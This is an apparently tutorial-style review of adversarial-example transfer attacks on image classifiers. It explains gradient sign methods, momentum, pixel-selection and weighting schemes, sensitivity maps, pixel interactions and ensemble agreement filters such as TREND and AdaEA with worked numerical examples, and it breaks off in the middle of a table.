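# Choosing which pixels to perturb so that adversarial examples transfer to unseen models

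## Adversarial examples, transfer and three ways of choosing pixels

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most research uses photographs, where the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made one for every image and every network they tried. They also found that many of these images transferred, meaning that they fooled other networks, including one trained on entirely separate data.

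Transfer matters because an attacker often cannot inspect the system they want to fool. They can still compute a perturbation (the pattern of changes added to the image) on their own model and hope it also fools that system. Their model is called the surrogate model, or the source model in some papers. The target model is the one they test the perturbation on, and they don't use it to compute the perturbation.

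The standard attacks treat all pixels alike. Several groups have tried treating them unequally, on the theory that some pixels matter to many models and others only to the surrogate. They describe their methods as selecting, masking or weighting pixels, but these terms cover operations that affect the perturbation in quite different ways.

### The input gradient and the sign step

An image classifier turns an image $x$ into a score for each class, and a loss function $J(x,y)$ measures how badly those scores fit the true label $y$. An attack changes the image to raise the loss, without changing the network parameters that were trained to lower it. To do this, it needs the input gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, which has one number for every colour value of every pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if only that colour value increased.

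Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the sign of each number. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, regardless of the gradient's size.

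Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of $n$ input values, to explain why such small changes do so much damage. If the average size of a weight is $m$, and each value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. The shift can therefore grow with the number of values in the image while the limit $\epsilon$ stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 of its range shifts the output by about 4,700 times the average weight size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. One network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of its FGSM images when $\epsilon$ was a quarter of the brightness range, a fairly generous limit.

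A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, which goes stale as the image moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient before each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping function keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Most papers call this iterated attack I-FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that applies the same update from random starting points within the limit. They also trained networks on the images PGD produced, which is the usual way to get a robust model, one that resists such attacks. The resistance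 is only partial. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they ran.

Iteration makes the success rate on the surrogate itself, called the white-box success rate, much higher. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran both attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (CNN), with $\epsilon$ at 16/255. One step fooled it on 49.2% of images and ten steps on 99.6%.

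### Two kinds of budget

The limit on a perturbation is its budget. The formulas above use the most common kind, which caps the largest change to any one value. Another kind caps the number of pixels that change but lets each of them change a lot. Kurakin and colleagues illustrated the difference with a real attack, in which another group fooled face recognition using the frames of a pair of glasses. That group could alter only a small part of the picture, but heavily, whereas the sign step can alter the whole picture only slightly.

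*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) lowered the pixel cap to one. Changing a single pixel, found by evolutionary search without any gradient, could push 16.04% of test images from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) into at least one wrong class. The linear model suggests why the choice of pixels matters. Fifty pixels hold 150 colour values, so if their weights are average, even full-range changes to all of them shift the output by at most 150 times the average weight. The sign step shifted it by 4,700 times the average weight. An attack on few pixels therefore has to search for ones with far more influence than most. Sparse-PGD, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) ranks as the strongest white-box attack under a fixed pixel budget, alternates gradient steps on the pixel values with gradient steps on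 a mask of which pixels to change.

The set of pixels that a perturbation changes is its support, and the support's share of the image is the density. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that, for attacks that train a network to generate perturbations, researchers have usually reported density averaged over a dataset. Such an attack can change more pixels in hard images as long as it changes fewer in easy ones, so a strict limit on each image is a harder test.

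Some attacks use an ℓ1 budget, which caps the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. As *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) observes, this cap leaves the spread of those changes across pixels to the optimiser.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

The first transfer rates were modest. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into halves and trained small networks on each. Perturbations made using a network trained on one half fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half on 5.9% of test digits, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, the rate rose to 43%, while the rate for noise of the larger size stayed below 3%. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues later offered a geometric explanation in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). The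 directions that fool a model span a space of about 25 dimensions, two models share a good part of that space, and their decision boundaries (the surfaces where the predicted class changes) lie close together.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that stronger attacks on the surrogate transferred less well, even between very similar models. The experiment used two copies of Inception-v3, another CNN, that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training images. One-step perturbations transferred from the first copy to the second 56% of the time, and iterated ones 46%. An iterated variant that pushed each image towards its least likely class fooled the surrogate almost always but transferred 13% of the time. Kurakin et al. suggested that iterated attacks transfer less well because they overfit the surrogate's parameters.

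Those percentages count only images that had already fooled the surrogate. The same paper also gives the target's error rate over all the perturbed images, which is 52% for one step and 51% for iterated steps. The filter probably inflates the one-step attack's success rate, since the images on which a weak attack succeeds tend to be easy to attack. The unfiltered figures are flawed too, because they include images that the target would have got wrong anyway. A transfer success rate, the share of perturbed images that the target gets wrong, should therefore be reported with a statement of which images it counts. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count only those that fool the surrogate, while Wang and colleagues count every adversarial image.

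Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, tested only images that every network initially classified correctly. When they attacked Inception-v3 and tested the results on Inception-v4, a single-step attack succeeded on 23.5% of images and an iterated attack on 14.8%. They suggest that the iterated attack transfers less well because it greedily increases the surrogate's loss and ends at a local maximum specific to that network. Since varying the training data reduces overfitting, they tried varying the image during the attack. At each step, with probability one half, they randomly resized and padded it before computing the gradient. This raised the iterated attack's transfer rate to 35.5%, while white-box success stayed at 99.9%.

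In contrast, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared the two attacks across six ImageNet models and found that iterated steps transferred better for most pairs. The advantage was largest between similar models. From VGG-13 to VGG-16, two CNNs of nearly the same design, one step succeeded 58.8% of the time and iterated steps 90.7%. From VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, a CNN of a different design, one step did better, with 19.1% against 15.9%. This pattern fits the overfitting explanation fairly well, since a perturbation tailored to one network should also work on a very similar one. But Wu and colleagues took five large steps where Xie and colleagues took about eighteen small ones, so the choice of models may not fully explain why their results differ. Transfer also depended on direction, as iterated perturbations succeeded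 58.7% of the time from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 but only 15.9% in the other direction. Similarity between decision boundaries is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain transfer.

Momentum was the other early remedy, and it became the default. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, kept a running total of past gradients and took the sign of the total:

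$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t,y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and the division puts gradients from different steps on a common scale. Directions that persist across steps build up, while those that keep changing cancel out. When Xie and colleagues tested transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, the success rate was 36.6% with momentum and 63.9% with momentum and random resizing.

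More than a hundred transfer attacks have followed. Wang and colleagues reran many of them under one protocol, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate model and targets that included ViT, a transformer that uses attention between image patches. Plain I-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images and ViT on 7.5%, while GRA, a later gradient attack, reached 84.6% and 46.3%. Early success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well attacks transfer now, and beating only plain I-FGSM is weak evidence for a new method.

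### When the model labels every pixel

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to each pixel, whereas a classifier assigns one class to the whole image. The segmentation loss is therefore a sum or average of errors over all the labelled pixels, rather than the error on a single prediction.

The attack changes image pixels, which are the input, while each labelled pixel in the output has its own error. These two grids of pixels are easy to confuse because they usually have the same dimensions. The label at one position depends on a wide area of the image, so changing one image pixel can alter the errors at many labelled pixels, raising some and lowering others.

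Success also needs a different measure, because a segmentation model is rarely completely right or wrong about an image. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels that have the label in both the model's output and the correct answer is divided by the number that have it in either, and the results are averaged over all classes. If 600 pixels are truly road, the model labels 500 as road, and 400 are in both groups, the score for road is 400/700, or about 57%. A lower mIoU under attack means a stronger attack, but the score has to be compared with the model's mIoU on clean images. Every class counts equally, so an attack that makes the model mislabel a few rare classes can lower the mIoU sharply even when most pixels keep their correct labels.

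### Three operations under one name

When a paper reports that it chooses or weights pixels, it may mean any of the following.

| Operation | What it acts on | What it can do in a plain sign step |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the support | The image pixels that the attack may change | Stop a pixel from moving; it cannot reverse the pixel's direction |
| Input mask | The parts of the image that the surrogate receives while the attack computes the gradient | Reverse the direction of pixels, including ones it leaves visible |
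| Loss weight | The labelled pixels whose errors make up a segmentation loss | Reverse the direction of any image pixel |

An agreement filter limits the support by dropping a pixel's gradient when several surrogates disagree about its direction. One kind of input mask blanks the regions that only one model relies on, so that the gradient has to come from elsewhere.

The last column follows from short algebra. Write $g_i$ for the gradient at image value $i$, and multiply it by a weight $w_i$ that is zero or positive. Then

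$$\mathrm{sign}(w_i g_i) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } w_i > 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } w_i = 0.\end{cases}$$

Weights of 0.01 and 100 give the same sign step, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign. An iterated attack with positive weights therefore produces the same second image as one without weights, and so the same gradient and the same later images. If someone multiplies the gradient by a smooth map of pixel importance that is positive everywhere and reports better transfer, the gain must have come from something other than the map's effect on a plain sign step.

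A segmentation loss behaves differently because its weights sit inside a sum. If $\ell_j$ is the error at labelled pixel $j$ and $\lambda_j$ its weight, the gradient at image value $i$ is

$$g_i = \sum_j \lambda_j \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

If two labelled pixels contribute +3 and −2 with equal weights, the sum is +1 and the image value at that point goes up. Doubling the second pixel's weight makes the sum 3 − 4 = −1, so the value goes down. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the perturbation's direction anywhere in the image, even when no weight is zero.

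An input mask $m$ changes the gradient indirectly, by changing the image the surrogate receives. That image is $m \odot x$, in which some values are set to zero. A network's gradient at one image guarantees little about its gradient at another, so signs can flip at the pixels that remain visible. If the attack differentiates through the mask, the gradient at the masked pixels is zero for that pass. A new mask at the next step can expose those pixels again, so the perturbation may still cover the whole image by the end.

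The rule about positive weights holds only when the sign is taken last. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies its weights after taking the sign. It sorts the gradient values into 64 groups by size and multiplies each sign by a factor that runs from 1/64 for the smallest group to just under 2 for the largest. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, this raised transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 from 36.5% to 45.6%, and to ViT from 7.5% to 9.5%. Gradient size evidently carries some information that transfers, though momentum alone did better on both targets. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2022) replaces the sign with a rescaled gradient. Weights also matter when the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, because Dong and colleagues then divide the gradient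 by its length, which keeps the proportions between pixels. They also matter in an attack that changes only the few pixels with the largest gradients, because they can change which pixels rank highest.

Momentum is the most important exception in practice because so many attacks use it. It adds up gradients from several steps before taking the sign, so weights can affect the result. A weight that stays the same at every step still cancels out if it is applied after the normalisation, but one that varies between steps can change the sign. For example, with $\mu = 1$, contributions of +3 and then −2 move the value up on the second step, but doubling the weight at that step moves it down. Even fixed weights can change the sign in a close case if the attack applies them before the normalisation, because they change how much each step counts in the total. A weight of zero does not reliably hold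 a pixel still either, because the total from earlier steps keeps moving it unless the attack applies the filter to the total itself.

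## What it means for one pixel to transfer better than another

An attacker who wants adversarial examples to transfer needs to rank pixels by how changing each one would affect models they can't inspect. The easiest ranking is instead by influence, meaning how strongly the surrogate's loss responds to a change in each pixel.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, provide the algebra that separates the two. They define the transferability of a perturbation as the loss it produces on the target, and they treat that loss as roughly linear near the original image. If $g^t$ is the target's gradient, a perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i g^t_i$. In a sign step, $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g^s_i)$, where $g^s$ is the surrogate's gradient. The contribution of pixel $i$ (strictly, of one colour value of one pixel)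 is therefore

$$\underbrace{\epsilon\,|g^s_i|}_{\text{to the surrogate's loss}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g^s_i)\,g^t_i}_{\text{to the target's loss}}.$$

The first expression measures a pixel's influence, and the second measures its transfer. The size of the surrogate's gradient appears only in the first. For transfer, the surrogate supplies only a direction, and the pixel helps if the target's gradient is large and points the same way. Attackers seldom know the target, so they want transfer to be high on average over the models they might face. A pixel that transfers well to one set of models may transfer badly to another.

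A perturbation can strongly influence the surrogate model but barely affect the target. Wu and colleagues showed this for directions in the whole image rather than for single pixels. They averaged the gradient of ResNet-34, the surrogate, over 1,000 noisy copies of an image to get a smoothed direction, then took the part of the raw gradient perpendicular to it. A small movement along either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small movement along the smoothed direction also changed the class predicted by DenseNet-121, the target, but even a large movement along the perpendicular direction did not.

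### Gradient size and gradient similarity

The size of the surrogate's gradient is easy to compute but is a poor predictor of transfer by itself. The size of the target's gradient matters more, because a sign step can raise the linearised loss by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |g^t_i|$. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that adversarial examples with larger gradients on the target tended to transfer better, whichever attack had produced them. This test used local models as stand-ins, since the commercial services in the study don't reveal their gradients. Even when the target's gradients are available, their size is an unreliable way to compare different kinds of model. In one experiment by Demontis and colleagues, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool.

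Gradient similarity compares directions instead. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i g^s_i\, g^t_i}{\lVert g^s\rVert_2\,\lVert g^t\rVert_2},$$

which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Demontis and colleagues showed that it has a direct meaning when the budget limits the perturbation's overall length. Under the linear approximation, $R$ is the loss increase that a transfer attack achieves as a fraction of what an attack on the target itself would achieve. They tested this on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines, training surrogates and targets on separate images. Pairs with higher cosines had more similar perturbations, and transfer attacks on them came closer to the white-box error rate.

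Two papers also provide more direct evidence than a correlation, because they controlled how similar the models' gradients were during training. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained eight pairs of small digit classifiers to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) also reduced transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by training models to have less similar gradients.

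For ordinary ImageNet models, though, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found cosines close to zero for every pair it compared. Adversarial examples still transfer between such models, because a slight alignment spread over many colour values can add up to a real increase in loss. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 colour values typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in size, so a cosine of 0.05 would be some 19 times larger than chance, even though it would look like zero in a table.

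A more basic problem with using the cosine to choose pixels is that it is one number for the whole image. It can be split into one product $g^s_i g^t_i$ per pixel, but pixels with very large gradients on the surrogate then dominate, even though a sign step moves them no further than any others. The cosine is also the same whichever model is the surrogate, although adversarial examples often transfer better in one direction than the other.

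### Adversarial sensitivity maps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, proposed a measure that discards most of the information about gradient size. Their adversarial sensitivity map gives every pixel and colour channel one of three labels:

$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |g_i| \le \tau,\\ +1 & \text{if } |g_i| > \tau \text{ and } g_i > 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } |g_i| > \tau \text{ and } g_i < 0.\end{cases}$$

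The printed formula omits the absolute value, which must be a slip, because without it every negative gradient would fall under the first case and no pixel could receive the label −1. They set the threshold $\tau$ to $10^{-5}$, compared two models by the cosine between their maps, and averaged over 100 images that all the models classified correctly.

Because the labels are only +1, −1 and 0, the cosine equals $(n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{opp}})/\sqrt{n_A n_B}$, where $n_{\text{same}}$ is the number of places where both models have the same nonzero label, $n_{\text{opp}}$ is the number where they have opposite labels, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of nonzero labels in the two maps.

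This invented example uses an image of four grey pixels, with gradients in units of $10^{-5}$ so that the threshold is 1. The last column gives the effect on model B's loss, in units of $10^{-5}\epsilon$, when an attacker takes a sign step computed on model A.

| Pixel | Gradient on A | Label on A | Gradient on B | Label on B | Effect on B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
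| 2 | −3 | −1 | −5 | −1 | +5 |
| 3 | +0.4 | 0 | +6 | +1 | +6 |
| 4 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

The maps agree at two pixels and oppose each other at one. A has three nonzero labels and B has four, so the similarity is $(2-1)/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29. The step raises B's loss by 10 units, while a sign step computed on B itself would raise it by 16.

Pixel 1 has the most influence on A but little on B. Pixel 3 has the least influence on A, and A's map labels it 0, yet it contributes the most to the transfer. If the attacker had used A's map as a filter and left pixel 3 alone, the gain would have dropped from 10 to 4. Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the maps to compare models and choose surrogates. Anyone using them to choose pixels would have to show that pixels below the threshold on the surrogate also have little influence on the targets.

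One comparison used four ordinary ImageNet classifiers and four robust ones, with a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a Swin transformer in each group. The ordinary models' maps of sensitive pixels look like noise, while the robust models' maps concentrate on meaningful parts of the picture. The similarity between maps was close to zero for two ordinary models and for an ordinary and a robust one, but positive for every pair of robust models, even across architectures. Transfer under a small budget followed roughly the same pattern.

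*Defense That Attacks* (2025) used integrated gradients, which attribute a model's output to its input pixels, and also found that robust models respond to more meaningful regions. But it describes the focus of ordinary models as localised, whereas Wang, Zheng and colleagues describe ordinary models' maps as broader than those of robust models. Both descriptions could be right, since the two methods measure different things, but a compact map may not always be a transferable one.

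The fixed threshold also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Robust models' gradients are much more concentrated around zero, so more of their pixels fall below $10^{-5}$ whatever the pattern. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient also shrinks as a model becomes more confident in the right answer. A sparse map can therefore reflect small gradients everywhere rather than a few sensitive regions. Labelling the same share of pixels on each model would help to distinguish these cases, but robust models might still agree, because agreement also depends on signs and positions.

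Wang, Zheng and colleagues built a second kind of map for purifiers, which are programs that clean an image before a classifier sees it. Because many purifiers are random or have no usable gradient, the researchers added random noise of 16/255 to the image five times and recorded how the purifier's output changed. A location gets 0 if the output barely changes in any trial. It gets −1 if the output always changes in the same direction even though the noise went in both directions, which means the purifier overrides small changes there. All other locations get +1, and these are the only ones an attacker can use.

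The maps of all the tested purifiers, including simple blurs, JPEG compression and diffusion models, had positive cosine similarity with one another. But cosine similarity rises as much when two purifiers override changes in the same places as when they leave the same places exposed, and only exposed places help an attacker. Counting the places that both purifiers leave exposed (labelled +1) would be a more direct test.

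### Opposite directions and single-model pixels

Suppose a pixel strongly affects every model, but brightening it helps fool half of them and darkening it helps fool the other half. A measure based only on the size of the effect will rank this pixel near the top. But its average transfer is about zero, because changing it in either direction helps the attack on some models and hurts it about equally on others. A measure of transfer therefore has to keep the sign of the effect on each model.

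*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on making gradients disagree, measures what it calls gradient consensus by the square of the cosine, which is 1 both for identical gradients and for exactly opposite ones. When the gradients are opposite, an attack that raises the loss on one model lowers it on the other, so a perfect consensus score would coincide with the worst possible transfer. The ordinary cosine and the sensitivity maps avoid this problem because opposite signs reduce the measured similarity.

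A pixel that matters greatly to only one model can hurt transfer, depending on the budget. If the budget caps the change to each pixel, changing this one doesn't directly limit the attack, since every other pixel can still move by the full $\epsilon$. In the linear approximation, leaving it unchanged would not affect transfer. If the budget caps the number of changed pixels, it takes a place that could have gone to a pixel that affects more models. Demontis and colleagues show that under an ℓ1 budget, the best linear attack on the surrogate changes the pixels where the surrogate's gradient is largest, so it will favour single-model pixels whenever their gradients are large enough.

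Masking a single-model pixel could still help under a per-pixel cap, but only by changing what happens at other pixels.

### When the effect depends on other pixels

All the measures so far score each pixel at a fixed image, but the attack changes the image, and the gradient changes with it. If pixel $j$ changes by $\delta_j$, the gradient at pixel $i$ becomes approximately $g_i + H_{ij}\delta_j$, where $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the two pixels. If $g_i$ is +1 and changing pixel $j$ adds −3, the gradient becomes −2 and the best direction for pixel $i$ reverses.

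*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the gradients of surrogate and target models during an I-FGSM attack and found that they could grow increasingly different after some initial steps. Two models with similar gradients at a pixel on the original image may therefore have different gradients there halfway through the attack.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, studied this dependence with tools from game theory. They treat the perturbed pixels as players who cooperate to fool the model. Let $v(S)$ be the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the right one when only the pixels in the set $S$ carry their perturbation. The Shapley value of a pixel is the average amount that it adds to $v$, over all the sets it could join, with a standard weighting.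 The interaction between pixels $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ ranges over sets that contain neither pixel. This form comes from a later extension by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, who compare a positive interaction to "1+1>2". They also show that $I_{ij}$ is approximately $\delta_i H_{ij} \delta_j$, which connects it to the changing gradient above.

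Suppose a perturbation has only two pixels. Each adds 1 to $v$ alone, and together they add 5, so their interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. Adding one of them to the clean image raises $v$ by 1, removing it from the finished perturbation lowers $v$ by 4, and its Shapley value is 2.5. All three are correct measures of the pixel's contribution. They differ because the first is taken without the other pixel, the second is taken with it, and the Shapley value averages the two. If the pixels did not interact, all three would be equal.

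A single pixel's score is well defined only for a given image, size and direction of change, set of target models, and assumption about the rest of the perturbation. The Shapley value handles the rest of the perturbation by averaging over which other pixels are perturbed. Averaging it again over many target models would give a proper transfer score, but that would require access to those models and a prohibitive number of evaluations, so practical methods use gradients. A gradient score corresponds to changing that pixel alone by a tiny amount.

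Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that interactions are themselves a sign of overfitting. They made perturbations of equal length on two ResNets and two DenseNets, varied the attack's settings, and tested each perturbation on the other family. Those with larger average interactions on the surrogate transferred less well. Computing one pair's interaction exactly is intractable for a large image, but the average over all pairs has a much cheaper formula:

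$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega\setminus\{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the full set of $n$ perturbed units. They then added a penalty on this average to the attack. With a cap of 16/255 per pixel value, transfer rose from 37.6% to 63.0% from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4, and from 65.4% to 86.0% from ResNet-34 to DenseNet-201. The penalty favors perturbations that still work when any one unit is missing, and units that do some damage alone. Because working with individual pixels required too much computation, they divided the image into a 16 by 16 grid. Each cell of a 224-pixel image holds 196 pixels, so the experiment supports reducing interactions between regions but doesn't test a ranking of individual pixels.

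The theory behind it is weaker than the experiments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a second-order approximation to the loss and usually leave out the sign and clipping operations that practical attacks rely on. They also concede that transferability is mathematically ill-defined without some knowledge of the target, so they assume that models share some visual concepts but differ in their second-choice class. Part of the original motivation was that iterated attacks have larger interactions and transfer less well than one-step attacks, but Wu and colleagues found that iterated attacks don't always transfer less well. The penalty might also work partly because it averages gradients over incomplete perturbations, much as random resizing averages them over altered images.

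### Perturbations that survive a shift

A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions should fail when shifted by a few pixels. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) measures this by keeping the image still and shifting the perturbation by up to $k$ pixels horizontally and vertically. The perturbation's local invariance is the fraction of the $(2k+1)^2$ positions at which it still fools the surrogate. With $k = 5$, there are 121 positions.

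Perturbations from ordinary attacks often failed after a slight shift. When Liu and Wang compared attacks on ResNet-50, those whose perturbations better withstood such shifts, a property called local invariance, generally transferred better. They then built an attack that averages the gradient over 30 randomly shifted copies of the perturbation at each step. Adding this to the momentum attack raised the success rate from 45.9% to 62.0% on DenseNet-121 and from 10.5% to 19.1% on ViT. Their overall average, which includes the surrogate, rose from 28.5% to 37.9%, and the average over the other 17 models and defences rose from 24.6% to 34.5%.

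At the first step there is no perturbation to shift, so averaging over shifts amounts to blurring the gradient map, and each pixel's direction depends on its neighbours' gradients as well as its own. An isolated pixel with a strong influence on the surrogate can therefore move against its own gradient. For example, if a pixel has a gradient of +5 and its eight neighbours have −1 each, an equal average over the nine is negative, so the pixel's value decreases.

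This suggests that a pixel-by-pixel map of weak points is finer than necessary, and that scores for small neighbourhoods might transfer just as well. But a shift moves the whole perturbation together, so every pixel keeps the same neighbours. Nearby pixels could therefore still interact strongly, and scattering the same changes at random within a region might not work. The finding also comes from perturbations that cover most of the image, so it may not apply to attacks that change only a few pixels. The shifts may not account for all of the improvement in transfer, because the attack computes 30 gradients per step where the plain momentum attack computes one, and averaging gradients over random noise also helps transfer.

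Random resizing and padding, which Xie and colleagues introduced, can reduce transfer when the surrogate is robust. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that on ImageNet it raised average transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 by 14.9 percentage points but lowered it from two robust surrogates by 9.9 and 7.5 points. Resizing had about four times the effect of the shift that comes with the padding, so the result is stronger evidence against changing scale than against small shifts. They tentatively suggest that altering the image displaces the gradient on every surrogate, which helps only when the gradient contains noise that averaging can remove. A robust model's gradient contains little noise, so exact locations in it may be worth keeping.

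## Keeping the pixels on which several surrogate models agree

Since attackers can't measure a pixel's effect on unseen models, they can use several surrogate models and perturb only the pixels that attacks on those surrogates would change in the same direction.

Most attacks on several surrogates start by averaging across the models. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* averaged the models' predicted probabilities. Dong and colleagues also tried averaging the losses and averaging the logits, which are the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes averaging logits as the best of the three. Averaging losses is the easiest to analyse, because the gradient at each image value is then the average of the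 surrogates' gradients there.

### When one surrogate dominates

When the gradients of several surrogates are averaged, one model with a large gradient can determine the sign. If three surrogates have gradients of +10, −1 and −1 at some image value, the average is positive, so a sign step raises the first model's loss but lowers the loss of the other two. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, call this gradient domination. Their example uses three versions of ResNet-18, two of which first reduce each colour value to one or two bits. For the image they show, the signs of the average gradient almost exactly matched those of a single model's gradient.

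Their unanimous-direction rule moves an image value only if every surrogate wants to move it the same way. If $s_i^k$ is the sign of model $k$'s gradient at image value $i$, the step direction is

$$d_i = \begin{cases} s_i^1 & \text{if } s_i^1 = s_i^2 = \dots = s_i^K,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This follows their description in words. The printed formula multiplies by the sign twice, which would turn every −1 into +1.

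The rule quickly becomes stricter as models are added. If the signs were unrelated, two models would agree on half of the image values, but five would agree on only one in 16. Ravikumar and colleagues found that the attack became less effective with more models, so they replaced the rule with a vote. The vote counts only the sign of each model's gradient and moves the image value in the majority direction. In the example above, the vote goes against the model with the gradient of +10. This attack succeeded up to 1.56 times as often as plain averaging, though the gap mostly closed once the budget reached about 0.03 of the brightness range.

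These results don't measure transfer, because the target was the ensemble of surrogates, which classified images by majority vote. An attack that gives each model one vote is well suited to that target. But the voting attack did better than the unanimous rule while dropping far fewer pixels, so ignoring gradient size may matter more than requiring the models to agree.

### How AdaEA weights models and filters pixels

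*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested an agreement filter on models that were not used to create the adversarial examples. Its method, AdaEA, combines the filter with a weight for each surrogate and recomputes both at every step.

To get the weights, AdaEA takes a trial sign step with each surrogate's gradient and measures how much it hurts the others. Let $s_{k,i}$ be model $k$'s loss after a trial step that uses model $i$'s gradient. Dividing by $s_{k,k}$, the loss after a step with model $k$'s own gradient, puts the models on a common scale. The weight of model $i$ is then

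$$w_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}.$$

Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10, which makes the weights quite sensitive to small differences between the surrogates' ratios. If two surrogates have ratios of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. AdaEA applies these weights to the models' outputs before it computes the loss, so the weights can reverse the direction in which a pixel is perturbed.

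At each pixel, the disparity-reduced filter then treats a model's gradients for the three colour channels as a vector and computes the cosine between the vectors of two models. With more than two models, it averages the cosines over all pairs. If the result is −0.3 or lower, AdaEA sets the pixel's ensemble gradient to zero before taking the sign.

The following invented example has two models and three positions, and it averages the models' losses with equal weights. The last three columns show which way each colour value moves.

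| Position | Gradient on A | Gradient on B | Cosine | Plain average | With AdaEA's filter | Unanimous rule |
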